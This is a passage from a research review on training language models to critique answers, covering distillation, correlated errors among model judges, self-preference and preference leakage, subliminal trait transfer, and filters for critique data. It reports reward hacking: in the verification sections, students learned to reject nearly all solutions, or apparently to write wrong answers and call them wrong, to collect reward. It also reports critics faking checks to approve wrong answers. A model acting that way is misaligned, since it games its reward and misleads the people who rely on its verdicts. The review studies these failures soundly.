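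The researchers tested this with Qwen3-1.7B as the student and the larger Qwen3-4B as the teacher. They took 150 correct and 150 incorrect solutions by the student and cut each one at seven points. The teacher then tried to solve each problem 16 times from the start and 16 times from each cut. For 85 of the incorrect solutions, the teacher solved the problem from the start at least half the time. On these, its accuracy fell from 0.82 at the start to 0.29 at the last cut. Its accuracy stayed at 0.93 or above on the correct solutions, so the length of the text did not cause the drop.

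The teacher often followed the student's mistake. The share of its continuations that ended in the student's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%, and by then these made up half of the teacher's failures.

Next, the researchers asked the teacher to list the errors in the same unfinished solutions, without giving it the correct answer. A third model, Qwen3-8B, which had the correct answer, judged 73% to 81% of the listed errors to be real. The share was 73% where the teacher almost never recovered from the error and 74% where it nearly always did. A second experiment with a smaller student gave similar results. Accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.38, and 77% to 84% of the listed errors were judged to be real.

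Even where the teacher's continuation would mostly lead the student to a wrong answer, the errors the teacher lists are about as trustworthy as anywhere else. This is a good argument for using critiques in training. Tsui's results suggest that the difference arises because the student's text appeared as the beginning of the teacher's own reply when the teacher continued a solution, but as a student's work when it wrote a critique. Nobody tested this explanation on these solutions.

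But the 73% to 81% figures measure precision, and a precise critic can still miss many errors, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on the grid puzzles. The researchers point out that they measured whether the listed errors were valid, not how many errors the teacher found.

Several details of the test also favoured precision:

- The instructions told the teacher to report no error rather than guess.
- A listed error counted as real even if it only repeated an earlier mistake or followed from it, so a teacher could score well without finding where the solution first went wrong.
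- All 85 solutions were to problems the teacher could usually solve, which leaves out most cases where it lacks the knowledge.
- The judge was another Qwen model, which may share some of the teacher's misconceptions.

The training method built on this result, CriticOPD, works as follows:

1. The student solves a problem, and a program checks the final answer.
2. If the answer is wrong, the teacher sees the correct answer and lists the errors in the solution.
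3. The student keeps its solution up to the end of the paragraph with the last listed error, reads the critique and writes the rest again.
4. The teacher scores the new part with the critique in view. The student trains on the new part without the critique.

If the teacher lists no error in a wrong solution, the student trains on that solution by ordinary distillation. If the teacher misses an error before the cut, that error stays in the text the student continues from.

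CriticOPD raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 50.1 with ordinary distillation to 54.7 for the 1.7-billion-parameter student, and from 34.8 to 38.9 for a smaller one. The researchers then trained the larger student with different feedback. These scores come from one run each:

| Feedback for the rewrite | Average score |
|---|---|
| Critique and correct answer | 54.6 |
| Critique only | 53.7 |
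| A fixed sentence saying that the solution contains errors | 53.1 |
| Correct answer only | 48.7 |
| None (ordinary distillation) | 50.2 |

Replacing the teacher's explanation with a fixed sentence still produced about two thirds of the gain. The teacher's critique determined where the student started again, but the student never saw the explanation, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on reading a good one. The result is also little evidence about blind spots, because a program had already found the wrong answers and the teacher had the correct ones.

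### Would several teachers see more?

Adding teachers is an obvious remedy, because one may notice what another misses. Suppose three teachers each miss 20% of errors, and an objection from any one of them is enough. If their misses are independent, all three miss

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or 0.8% of errors. If they all miss the same ones, they jointly miss 20%, and the second and third teachers add nothing. In a corpus with 10,000 errors, that is the difference between 80 and 2,000 that nobody notices.

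Using several teachers increases false flags, even when the teachers are independent. If each flags 5% of correct answers, about 14% of correct answers get at least one false flag. Requiring two objections would reduce this, but 10.4% of errors would then get through instead of 0.8%.

The errors of real models are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how over 350 models answered multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. Pairs of more accurate models chose the same wrong option more often, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the grader marked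 the wrong answers that both had given as correct.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that corrects for how often accurate models agree anyway. It also found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own (average correlation 0.84). Some of this is because similar models were also more accurate, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers by a small model from its own family and 67% of those by a larger Llama model, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the same questions, by 51% to 41%.

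With two teachers, it is easy to calculate what a given correlation costs. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the standard formula for the probability that both accept the same false claim. If they do so with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, it is

p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)].

For two teachers that each miss 20%, this is 4% + ρ × 16%. The correlation between pairs doesn't settle the result for three teachers, as Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves. It only limits the range:

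| Relation between the teachers' misses | Two teachers both miss | All three miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4% | 0.8% |
| Correlation of 0.4 between each pair | 10.4% | between 0.8% and 10.4% |
| Identical | 20% | 20% |

A correlation of 0.4 is realistic. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families, who decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. A standard formula for the effective number of independent votes among k judges is k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation. It gives 2.2 for these nine judges and 1.7 for three teachers with the same correlation. The nine judges' majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best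 single judge on 71.8%.

These items may exaggerate the problem a little. Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagree about, and counted a judge as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. Some of the shared errors could be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose.

Chen found that all 67 models tested failed the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), even though these were mathematics problems with definite answers. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. The true rate is uncertain because there were so few problems, and a faulty answer key would look the same in the data as a blind spot shared by every model. But the result suggests that real teachers may be nearer the upper end of the range in the table than pairwise correlations imply.

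Choosing teachers from different companies does not help much. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36), but both models still accepted 8.9% of false claims in the mixed pairs, compared with 9.8% in the same-family pairs. With another type of classifier, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs.

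This follows from the formula. For two teachers that each miss 20%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces their joint misses from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving each teacher's miss rate reduces them to 4.2%. A second teacher is worth having, but someone who can make only one improvement should probably choose more accurate teachers over more varied ones.

In these studies, the models separately answered the same questions or judged the same claims. None of the studies measured several critics commenting on a student's answer. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's work, since a persuasive wrong answer can mislead every critic that reads it.

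### Evidence that students inherit blind spots

The most direct experiment so far used images rather than critiques. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Practice and What to Trust*, trained an image generator on pictures made by a teacher generator. The teacher had learned from a reward that checked the positions of boxes drawn around the objects. To satisfy "on top of", one box only had to be above the other, so the teacher often drew objects floating in mid-air. A checker that used the same rule accepted these pictures as training material for the student.

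The student was good at this task before the training. It scored 94.0 on a test of 200 prompts about objects that should touch, while the teacher scored 77.3. The researchers then put 119 "on top of" pictures into a training set of 1,000. If a second check had confirmed that the objects touched, the student scored 89.9 after training. Replacing some of these pictures with floating ones that the box checker had accepted gave the following results:

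| Share of the 119 pictures replaced | Share of the whole training set | Score on touching objects |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 89.9 |
| 28% | 3.3% | 84.1 |
| 55% | 6.5% | 81.8 |
| 82% | 9.8% | 76.1 |

Scores on general tests of position and counting changed by a point or less throughout, so an average over many skills would have hidden the damage.

Two comparisons suggest that the cause was a blind spot shared by the teacher and the checker. The choice of check made no real difference with pictures from the original generator, which rarely drew floating objects. Pictures from another teacher that rarely made this mistake also did no harm when the box checker selected them. The evidence is limited because the researchers trained only three students per condition and used models, not people, for scoring. But it shows that a student can pick up a new flaw because nothing in the pipeline caught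 it.

This evidence is closest to the case where a language model learns to repeat answers its teacher has approved. It is weaker evidence about students that learn to write critiques, because those students imitate the teacher's approval, not the flawed answer.

For language models, the evidence is less direct. In *Mid-Harness* (2026), a model learned from GPT-5.6 Sol to choose between possible actions for an agent, and its choices came to match the teacher's more often. It may have copied the teacher's mistakes, or it may have learned to make the right choice where the teacher does. The measurements covered agreement but not correctness, so they can't separate these explanations. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) shows in theory that a student can keep getting closer to its teacher while its true performance stalls at a level set by the teacher's errors.

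Other evidence suggests that students don't inherit all of their teacher's errors. Goel and colleagues trained larger models (the students) on labels from smaller ones (the supervisors). On questions that the supervisor got wrong but that a copy of the student could answer after training on correct labels, the students were right 71.9% of the time, so they repeated the supervisor's error on at most about 28%. Students also gained more from the training when their mistakes had initially differed from the supervisor's. But these results mix isolated errors with regular ones, and a student is less likely to copy isolated ones.

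The studies of correlated errors don't show that students inherit blind spots from their teachers. Two models can share a blind spot because they learned from similar texts, even if neither trained on the other's output. A student that misses the same errors as its teacher may have missed them before it trained on any critiques. To rule this out, researchers could take two teachers with different blind spots, have both critique the same answers to the same questions, and train a separate copy of one student on each teacher's critiques. If each copy came to miss the errors that its own teacher misses, and caught the ones that only the other teacher misses, the critiques would be the most likely cause.

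## Does a student inherit its teacher's style and preferences?

Even a correct critique can teach the student things that nobody chose to teach it. For a wrong answer to 3(x − 2) = 12, one teacher might write, "Wrong. The 3 has to multiply the −2 as well." Another might write, "Your last two steps are sound! There is just one small slip in the first line, where the 3 should also multiply the −2." Both critiques explain the same mistake correctly, but a student trained on 50,000 critiques by the first teacher would probably write very differently from one trained on the second teacher's.

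The student could pick up the length, layout and stock phrases of the teacher's critiques. It could also pick up how readily the teacher praises or finds fault, and how sure the teacher sounds. Or it could come to share the teacher's preferences and favour the same kinds of answer, even when others are equally good.

Researchers can measure changes in style by comparing the student's ordinary answers before and after training. They can also test whether it still follows instructions about format, since a student that has learned to use one layout may be less able to produce another. To measure changes in preference, they can have the student choose between equally good answers and check whether training moves its choices towards its teacher's.

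Severity is easy to confuse with skill. In the programming test by Elasky and colleagues, gpt-oss-120B approved 53% of wrong answers and flagged 4% of correct ones, while Qwen3.5-35B approved 37% and flagged 16%. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the two qualities. If H is the share of wrong answers that a critic rejects and F the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

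skill = z(H) − z(F) and leniency = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The two critics have skills of 1.7 and 1.3, but their leniency is 0.9 and 0.3. If a student's leniency moves towards its teacher's during training, it has picked up severity, whatever happens to its skill.

### Form: opposite results from the same critiques

Two research groups trained students on the same 50,000 GPT-4o critiques and got opposite results on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about form that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. Wang and colleagues found that the critiques improved the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Kapusuzoglu and colleagues found a large drop for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

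| Training text | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 76.9 |
| Web answers | 31.5 | 76.6 |
| A stronger model's answers | 32.5 | 77.5 |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 33.5 | 55.6 |
| Revised answers, with critiques in the context | not tested | 76.1 |

The starting models probably explain much of the difference. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model, trained on a large body of text but not to follow instructions. It had little instruction-following ability to lose, and almost any text in which a sensible reply follows a question seems to have helped. Training on raw web answers produced most of the gain, and training on critiques scored less than a point higher than training on answers that GPT-4o had approved (32.8). The Llama model had already learned to follow instructions, so further training could weaken that ability.

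The training target may explain why only the critiques made the student forget. Training on answers continues what the student learned before, which is to reply to the user, while training on critiques teaches it to comment on somebody else's reply. These critiques also all follow much the same pattern, with a short assessment and a fixed closing line.

The training loss fits this account. An instruction-tuned model is trained to write answers, so it gives the opening words of a critique a low probability, which raises the loss. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues found that the loss spiked early in training on critiques but declined smoothly when the targets were revised answers. The Llama student's other skills changed much less than its instruction-following. It lost 4.1 points on a set of hard reasoning tasks and gained 0.6 on Python programming, so the critiques don't seem to have caused general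 damage.

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues go further and call the problem fundamental to training on critiques. The Qwen results make that hard to accept, and the two groups also used different training settings. Wang and colleagues processed 512 critiques per update, so one pass through the corpus took about 98 updates. At the 64 per update that Kapusuzoglu and colleagues report, the same pass would take about 780, though their updates were smaller. Settling the question would require training the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model on the same critiques with the same settings.

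A student can also seem to have lost ability when only the format of its answers has changed. When Kapusuzoglu and colleagues raised the learning rate, their critique-trained student's score fell from 32.7 to 10.3 on Minerva-Math, but only from 84.8 to 82.9 on school word problems. They scored answers by exact match, so a correct answer in an unexpected format could count as wrong. This may account for some of the drop, though bad training may simply reduce performance more on harder problems.

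Wang and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of mixing ordinary answers into the corpus. Adding 50,000 high-quality mathematics solutions lowered the average mathematics score from 57.1 to 54.8, and training on the critiques first and the solutions afterwards lowered it to 51.6. They measured only mathematics, so the mixture may still have protected other skills.

They also tested their students on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades open-ended replies on a scale of 1 to 10. The critique-trained student scored 6.49, compared with 4.79 for the untrained model and 5.38 for a student that imitated GPT-4o's answers. Bias in the grading probably doesn't explain the critique-trained student's lead. GPT-4 might give higher scores to text that resembles GPT-4o's, but the student that imitated GPT-4o's answers should have benefited from this at least as much.

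One of the student's own critiques shows a small but direct trace of the teacher's format. Wang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to end every critique with a verdict and an end marker in square brackets. When they asked the trained student to check its own solution to a problem about bowls and glasses, it ended with the same marker. The instructions they print for that test call for a verdict but don't include a marker.

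A student that only reads critiques has less chance to copy their wording. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues compared 50,000 critiques with the revised answers that served as targets, and found that the two shared 16.6% of their tokens but only 5.7% of their two-token sequences. Some of the shared tokens are bound to be mathematical terms. The student's solutions still changed in form. On a set of 30 competition problems, their average length grew from 477 words to 2,110, and the student solved five problems instead of one. The extra length may well have helped.

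### Copying the sound of expertise

Style can improve much faster than substance, which makes a student look better than it is. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on conversations with ChatGPT. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 crowdworkers rated around 70% of the best model's replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

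On factual questions, exams and programming tests with known answers, however, more imitation data brought little improvement and sometimes made the students worse. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitator both explain how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, each with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's explanation is mostly correct, but Gudibande and colleagues mark the imitator's as completely inaccurate. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowdworkers', so using a model as the judge did not prevent the same misjudgments.

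But students did learn substance when the training was narrow. After training on 6,000 examples of ChatGPT answering one type of factual question, they answered that type much more accurately. Later results in mathematics fit this result better than they fit the paper's title. When Wang and colleagues trained models to imitate GPT-4o's answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved a lot, but the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B did not. Imitation can therefore teach more than style, at least when the student's earlier training has prepared it for the subject.

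Critiques have an especially persuasive style, which a student can learn to copy without learning to check anything. For example, GPT-4o wrote a critique approving the wrong roots of 43x²/5 + 5x + 28/5. The critique begins with a promise to verify the solution step by step, then multiplies √213 by √19.67 to get the √4191 in the answer, and concludes that the answer "must be correct". Nothing in the problem produces 19.67, which is simply the number that makes the two sides match.

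### Severity: praise, fault-finding and doubt

*Shepherd* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a critic with seven billion parameters and compared it with two others of the same size, Alpaca and SelFee. Alpaca tended to approve every answer, while SelFee was often vague or answered the question itself instead of judging the answer. Only SelFee had trained on model-written feedback, as part of 178,000 examples from ChatGPT. Alpaca had learned from ChatGPT's replies to general instructions, so its praise shows what can happen without training in criticism. Results from models this old are weak evidence about current critics.

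Shepherd instead learned from critiques written by users of the forums Stack Exchange and Reddit and by paid annotators. This brought a different tone. To find useful critiques among the forum replies, the researchers searched for words such as "absolutely", "wrong" and "disagree", which favours people with blunt opinions. One critique in the training data begins, "You are obviously wrong". The researchers also joined the annotators' comments with words like "Firstly" and "Besides", so some of the stock phrases came from the researchers rather than from the annotators or a model.

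GPT-4o's severity is harder to describe. It rejected the answers about mitosis and spheres, even though its comments on both were largely favourable. The instructions allowed only two verdicts, and in these cases it treated an answer with any flaw as a failure. Across the corpus, though, it seems to have missed more errors than it falsely flagged. Its severity may therefore vary with the material, perhaps strict for explanations and lenient for calculations, but two printed cases can't establish that.

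The balance of verdicts can also affect severity, even if every verdict is true. Let *a* be the share of critiques in the corpus that approve the answer. Suppose an answer has features that are L times as common among correct answers as among wrong ones, and the student can't tell any more than that. If all the verdicts are true, the student minimises its loss by learning the odds

P(approve) / P(reject) = L × a / (1 − a).

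If L is 3 and half of the critiques are approvals, the student approves with probability 75%. If only 20% are approvals, the odds are 3 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.75, so the probability falls to 43%. A student that always picks the more probable verdict would then reject the answer. Developers who collect critiques mainly of failed attempts could therefore end up with an overly harsh student, even if every critique in the corpus is correct.

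The tone of approvals and rejections may also differ. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues had a model rate 20,000 critiques, and it rated critiques of wrong answers as more informative and specific than critiques of correct ones. This is natural because there is less to explain when nothing is wrong, but a student that sees mostly approvals gets less practice in being specific.

### Preference: does the teacher favour its own kind?

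If a teacher favours answers that resemble its own, its critiques could pass that preference on to the student. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) provides evidence that models favour their own writing. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised 2,000 news articles, then judged pairs of summaries without being told who had written them.

A model may prefer its own summaries because they are better, so to test for bias, the researchers compared the preferences of both models in each pair. If quality alone explained the preferences, and GPT-4 preferred its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with an average confidence of 0.7, GPT-3.5 would prefer its own with an average confidence of 0.3. The two numbers should add up to 1, but the actual sums were higher, so at least one model in each pair was favouring itself.

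GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. After fine-tuning on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so over 90% of the time, and the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with its author and sometimes swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary had their own name on it. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the other set or with Llama 2.

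Panickssery and colleagues say their results support a causal link but don't prove it. They had no human ratings to control for quality, and Llama 2 reversed its choice in 89% of cases when the order of the summaries changed. They also cite other researchers' conflicting finding that GPT-4 recognised its own fables less than half the time. For critiques, the bias matters most when a model judges its own answers. GPT-4o's 50,000 critiques mostly avoid this because other models, such as Qwen-72B and Mixtral, prepared the answers.

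A teacher may also favour its students. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a student on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against one another. For two teachers i and j, let W(i, j) be the share of comparisons that the student of i wins when j is the judge. The preference leakage score is the average, over the two students, of

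[W(i, i) − A] / A, where A = [W(i, i) + W(i, j)] / 2.

If each student wins 60% of comparisons before its own teacher and 40% before the other, A is 50% and the score is 20%. The actual scores, averaged over two sets of questions, were:

| Teachers | Student: Mistral-7B | Student: Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

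The bias was large in two pairs and almost absent in the third. A score near zero doesn't prove that a judge is neutral, because the formula measures only disagreement between judges. If GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 have similar preferences, both could favour the same student for its style and the score would still be zero.

Li and colleagues then varied the link between the judge and the training data, using Mistral students and mostly the first pair of teachers:

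| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Answers by the judge | 23.6% |
| Answers by an earlier student of the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Answers by a close relative of the judge | 8.9% |
| Answers by a more distant relative | 2.8% |
| The judge's choices between two answers | 5.2% |

The bias hardly weakened when a second student trained on the first student's answers, so whatever the judges favoured had survived another round of training. The last row is the closest to training on critiques, because the teacher judged answers instead of writing them, and the effect there was much smaller. If two students are equally matched, a score of 5.2% means that each wins about 53% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 47% when the other teacher does. A written critique conveys a judgement in the teacher's own words, so its effect could be larger, but these students didn't train on critiques.

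The judges seem to respond partly to style. They were poor at recognising their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer with 82.4% accuracy. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic features, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. For Llama and Gemini it fell only from 18.8% to 14.6%. In a separate test against human judgements, paraphrasing the answers didn't reduce GPT-4's favouritism towards its students. The judges may also be responding to something besides surface style, or the rewriting may have failed to remove all of the style.

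Li and colleagues' results concern the teacher's preferences. They show that a teacher, or a closely related model, is a poor judge of how much its student has improved. They don't show that a student adopts its teacher's preferences, because the students didn't judge anything.

### Can preferences pass through unrelated text?

The strangest evidence comes from experiments on subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait from data that never mentions it. The effect depends on teacher and student sharing a base model. Cloud and colleagues introduced it in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe and repeat the standard experiment:

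1. A model receives the instruction that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. It then continues sequences of random numbers.
2. A filter removes every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. A second copy of the model, without the instruction, trains on about 10,000 of the replies.
4. The researchers ask the second copy for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes says cats. The instruction slightly changes which digits the teacher chooses, and the student has to match those choices to reduce its loss. Earlier work cited by Nief and colleagues traced the effect to the few positions where teacher and student would predict different digits. Excluding these positions from training eliminated the effect.

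Nief and colleagues found that the effect is real but fragile. They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the model's original weights W₀ fixed and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA.

B and A are narrow matrices, α scales the correction, and the rank r limits how complex the correction can be. In the test of a preference for wolves with Qwen2.5-7B, 8.9% of replies named a wolf before training. After training, the share was 50.4% at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers updated all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA.

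Whether the trait appeared also depended on the text before the question. One student was trained with an opening line saying that it was ChatGPT. When tested with the same line, it named a wolf in up to 97.9% of its replies. With Qwen's usual opening line, it did so less than 1% of the time, so a test using only that line would have missed the trait.

Gemma 3 also showed the effect, but Llama 3.1 didn't. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, which they trained through the company's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works, so Nief and colleagues can't say whether their explanation covers those results.

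The experiments used numbers rather than critiques, but they make it plausible that a model could pass on a preference through critiques of algebra, provided the student is a copy of the teacher and trains under suitable conditions. Such transfer is most relevant to methods in which a model criticises its own answers and then learns from the result. It is much less likely to explain anything a Qwen student learns from GPT-4o.

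### Why a fact check leaves these effects in place

The number sequences contained no claims about animals, so a fact check would not have removed any of them. Critiques do make claims, but a teacher's habits can show in which true things it mentions. One teacher might list six minor faults in an essay and another only the most serious. Every sentence in both critiques could pass a fact check, and the teachers' students would still learn different ideas of how much fault to find.

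Preferences are even harder to check because they often appear as opinions. "The numbered list makes this answer easy to follow" may be a reasonable comment on one answer. But if the teacher writes it about thousands of answers and rarely praises a good paragraph, the student learns to prefer lists. A checker that reads one critique at a time will miss this pattern, because it only shows up across the corpus.

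Removing false critiques can preserve the teacher's leniency. On the grid puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 approved 94 of 119 answers, or 79%. A perfect check of the verdicts would remove 24 false approvals and two false flags, leaving 70 approvals and 23 rejections. Approvals would still make up 75% of the corpus, although only 61% of the original answers were correct, because the check removes false approvals without replacing them with rejections. A student trained on the remaining critiques would see only true verdicts but could still learn to approve when in doubt.

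## Which automatic checks work, and what does each let through?

Few developers can pay people to read 50,000 critiques, but a program or another model can screen them before training. Comparing each critique's verdict with an answer key is easy but doesn't test the explanation. Stricter checks test whether a critique leads to a better answer, or verify its claims one by one.

An invented corpus of 1,000 critiques of wrong answers helps show how the checks differ. Of these critiques, 650 are sound, 250 reject the answer for the wrong reason, and 100 wrongly approve it. Without any check, 35% of the corpus is unsound.

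### Comparing the verdict with an answer key

A verdict check deletes every critique whose verdict disagrees with the answer key. In the invented corpus, it removes the 100 false approvals and keeps 900 critiques. Those 900 include all 250 wrong-reason critiques, so 28% of the remaining corpus is still unsound.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, used this check for GC-RL, a method that trains a model to solve problems and criticise solutions at the same time. They had GPT-5 write 1,885 initial critiques of solutions to mathematics problems, then removed those with a wrong verdict or an incorrect format, which left 1,339 (71%). They don't report how many failed for each reason, so GPT-5's rate of false verdicts could be anywhere up to 29%. They describe the remaining critiques as high-quality, but the filter didn't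 check the explanations in them.

Yang, Wang and colleagues explain why a correct verdict is weak evidence of a correct explanation. A model rarely reaches the right answer to a mathematics problem through faulty steps, but a verdict has only two possible values, so a critic that guesses is right half the time. Suppose a critic understands a share g of the answers and guesses on the rest. Its verdicts are right with probability g + (1 − g)/2, and the share of its correct verdicts that are lucky guesses is

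(1 − g)/(1 + g).

If a critic can judge 60% of cases correctly and guesses the rest at even odds, it gets 80% of its verdicts right, but a quarter of those are guesses. This shows only that critiques with wrong reasons can easily pass a check of the verdict. Yang, Wang and colleagues didn't count how many did.

The weakness matters more in reinforcement learning, because a student rewarded for correct verdicts can learn to get them right without checking the solutions. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, saw this happen when about 75% of the solutions in their training data were wrong. Their student soon called nearly every solution wrong, which earned the reward about three times out of four. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions solved the problem.

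GC-RL has a filter for this purpose. The student writes several answers to each question. If they are all right or all wrong, the filter discards them. Otherwise it keeps one right and one wrong answer, picked at random, for the student to criticise. Yang, Wang and colleagues compared this with two alternatives, using Qwen2.5-7B and five mathematics tests:

| Answers the student criticised | Problems solved | Correct verdicts |
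|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 57.3% | 74.9% |
| Random sample, with a higher reward for the rarer verdict | 58.0% | 77.4% |
| Balanced by the filter | 59.3% | 78.6% |

The filter helped, but it doesn't rule out other shortcuts. Yang, Wang and colleagues rewarded a student model only for its critiques and had it critique its own latest answers. The student seems to have drifted towards writing wrong answers and calling them all wrong. Those verdicts are correct, so a verdict check would pass them all. Students trained on a fixed set of answers did much better.

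### Giving the teacher a reference solution

Giving the teacher a correct solution while it writes can improve its critiques, whereas a verdict check can only delete bad ones.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, did this in a method called SCRIT, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as both teacher and student. Without a reference, the teacher often approved wrong solutions step by step, which they call "rubber-stamping". Their procedure is as follows:

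1. The teacher reads a correct solution and notes the key concepts, the critical steps and the likely pitfalls.
2. It criticises another solution to the same problem step by step, stopping at the first error.
3. It gives a verdict and the number of the first wrong step.
4. It corrects the solution from that step onwards.
5. The student trains to write the critique and the correction without seeing the reference.

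Tang and colleagues compared this with two other ways of producing critiques for the same problems. In one, the teacher had no reference. In the other, a model planted an error in a correct solution and then criticised the result. The students' correction score is the share of solutions for which the student reaches the right answer. For the error-finding score, the student must also locate the first error to within one step.

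| Critiques used for training | Correction score | Error-finding score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 53.0 | 37.8 |
| Written without a reference | 55.1 | 38.7 |
| Written about planted errors | 49.0 | unstable |
| Written with a reference | 58.3 | 45.1 |

The student learned almost nothing about finding errors from critiques written without a reference. Training on planted errors gave even worse results on correction, although the location of each error was known. Tang and colleagues found that the planted errors were too simple and repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips and mixed-up variables. The advantage of a reference fits the results of Zeng and colleagues, whose students did worse when the teacher no longer had inside information.

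A critic that sees a reference can easily reach the right verdict without understanding the error. Some of SCRIT's critiques approved every intermediate step and then rejected the last one, apparently because the final number didn't match. A critique can also locate the error correctly but get the correction wrong. In one test case, a critic flagged the same step as a human annotator but misunderstood the problem and "corrected" the number of handshakes to 22, when the answer was 12.

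The reference may also be wrong. Tang and colleagues had a Qwen mathematics model solve the problems and kept the answers that a related model rated highly. When people checked 100 of these answers, about 85% were right. If one of these answers is wrong, the teacher may receive a wrong solution as its reference, and a verdict check will then favour critiques that agree with the mistake.

Mirror-Critique, the method of Yang, Guo and colleagues, combines a reference solution with a verdict check. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, compared each solution with a correct one and wrote a critique. The researchers kept the critique only if its verdict was correct. They checked 30 surviving critiques from each of two sets by hand and found that 80.0% and 76.7% were accurate.

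In the best available count of what a verdict check lets through, 20% to 23% of the explanations were wrong, even though every critique had a correct verdict and was written by a teacher that had the correct solution. The samples are small, so the true share could be anywhere from about a tenth to over a third. A stronger teacher would probably make fewer such errors.

The critique that Yang, Guo and colleagues print as an example contains an error, although it correctly rejects the solution's answer of 65 and gives 56. The problem asks for the smallest number of games in a sixteen-team championship such that among any three teams, two have played each other. If teams are points and games are lines between them, any three points must have at least one line between them. But the critique's first paragraph applies this condition to the "complement graph", which has a line wherever two teams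 have *not* played. A championship with no games would satisfy that version. Two paragraphs later, the critique states the condition correctly.

The teacher also had instructions not to mention the reference. The critique therefore presents 56 as the result of checking the solution, when the teacher may have copied it from the reference. A student that learns to write such critiques will have no reference to copy from.

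### Testing a critique by the revision it produces

A revision check gives a model the critique, has it revise the answer, and keeps the critique if the new answer is correct or better than the old one. This tests the critique's explanation indirectly, since a false diagnosis should help less than a true one.

Suppose the 900 critiques that passed the verdict check go through a revision check. The revision succeeds after 80% of the sound critiques and 40% of the wrong-reason ones. The check keeps 520 sound and 100 wrong-reason critiques, so 16% of the 620 it keeps are wrong-reason. It also discards 130 sound critiques because the reviser failed to use them well.

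How well the check works depends on the ratio of these two success rates. Before it, there are 650 sound critiques to 250 unsound ones, or 2.6 to 1. Sound critiques are twice as likely to survive, so the ratio doubles to 5.2 to 1. The results for other revisers would be:

| Reviser | Success after a sound critique | Success after a wrong-reason critique | Critiques kept | Unsound share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
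| Weak | 50% | 10% | 350 | 7% |
| Medium | 80% | 40% | 620 | 16% |
| Strong | 95% | 80% | 818 | 24% |

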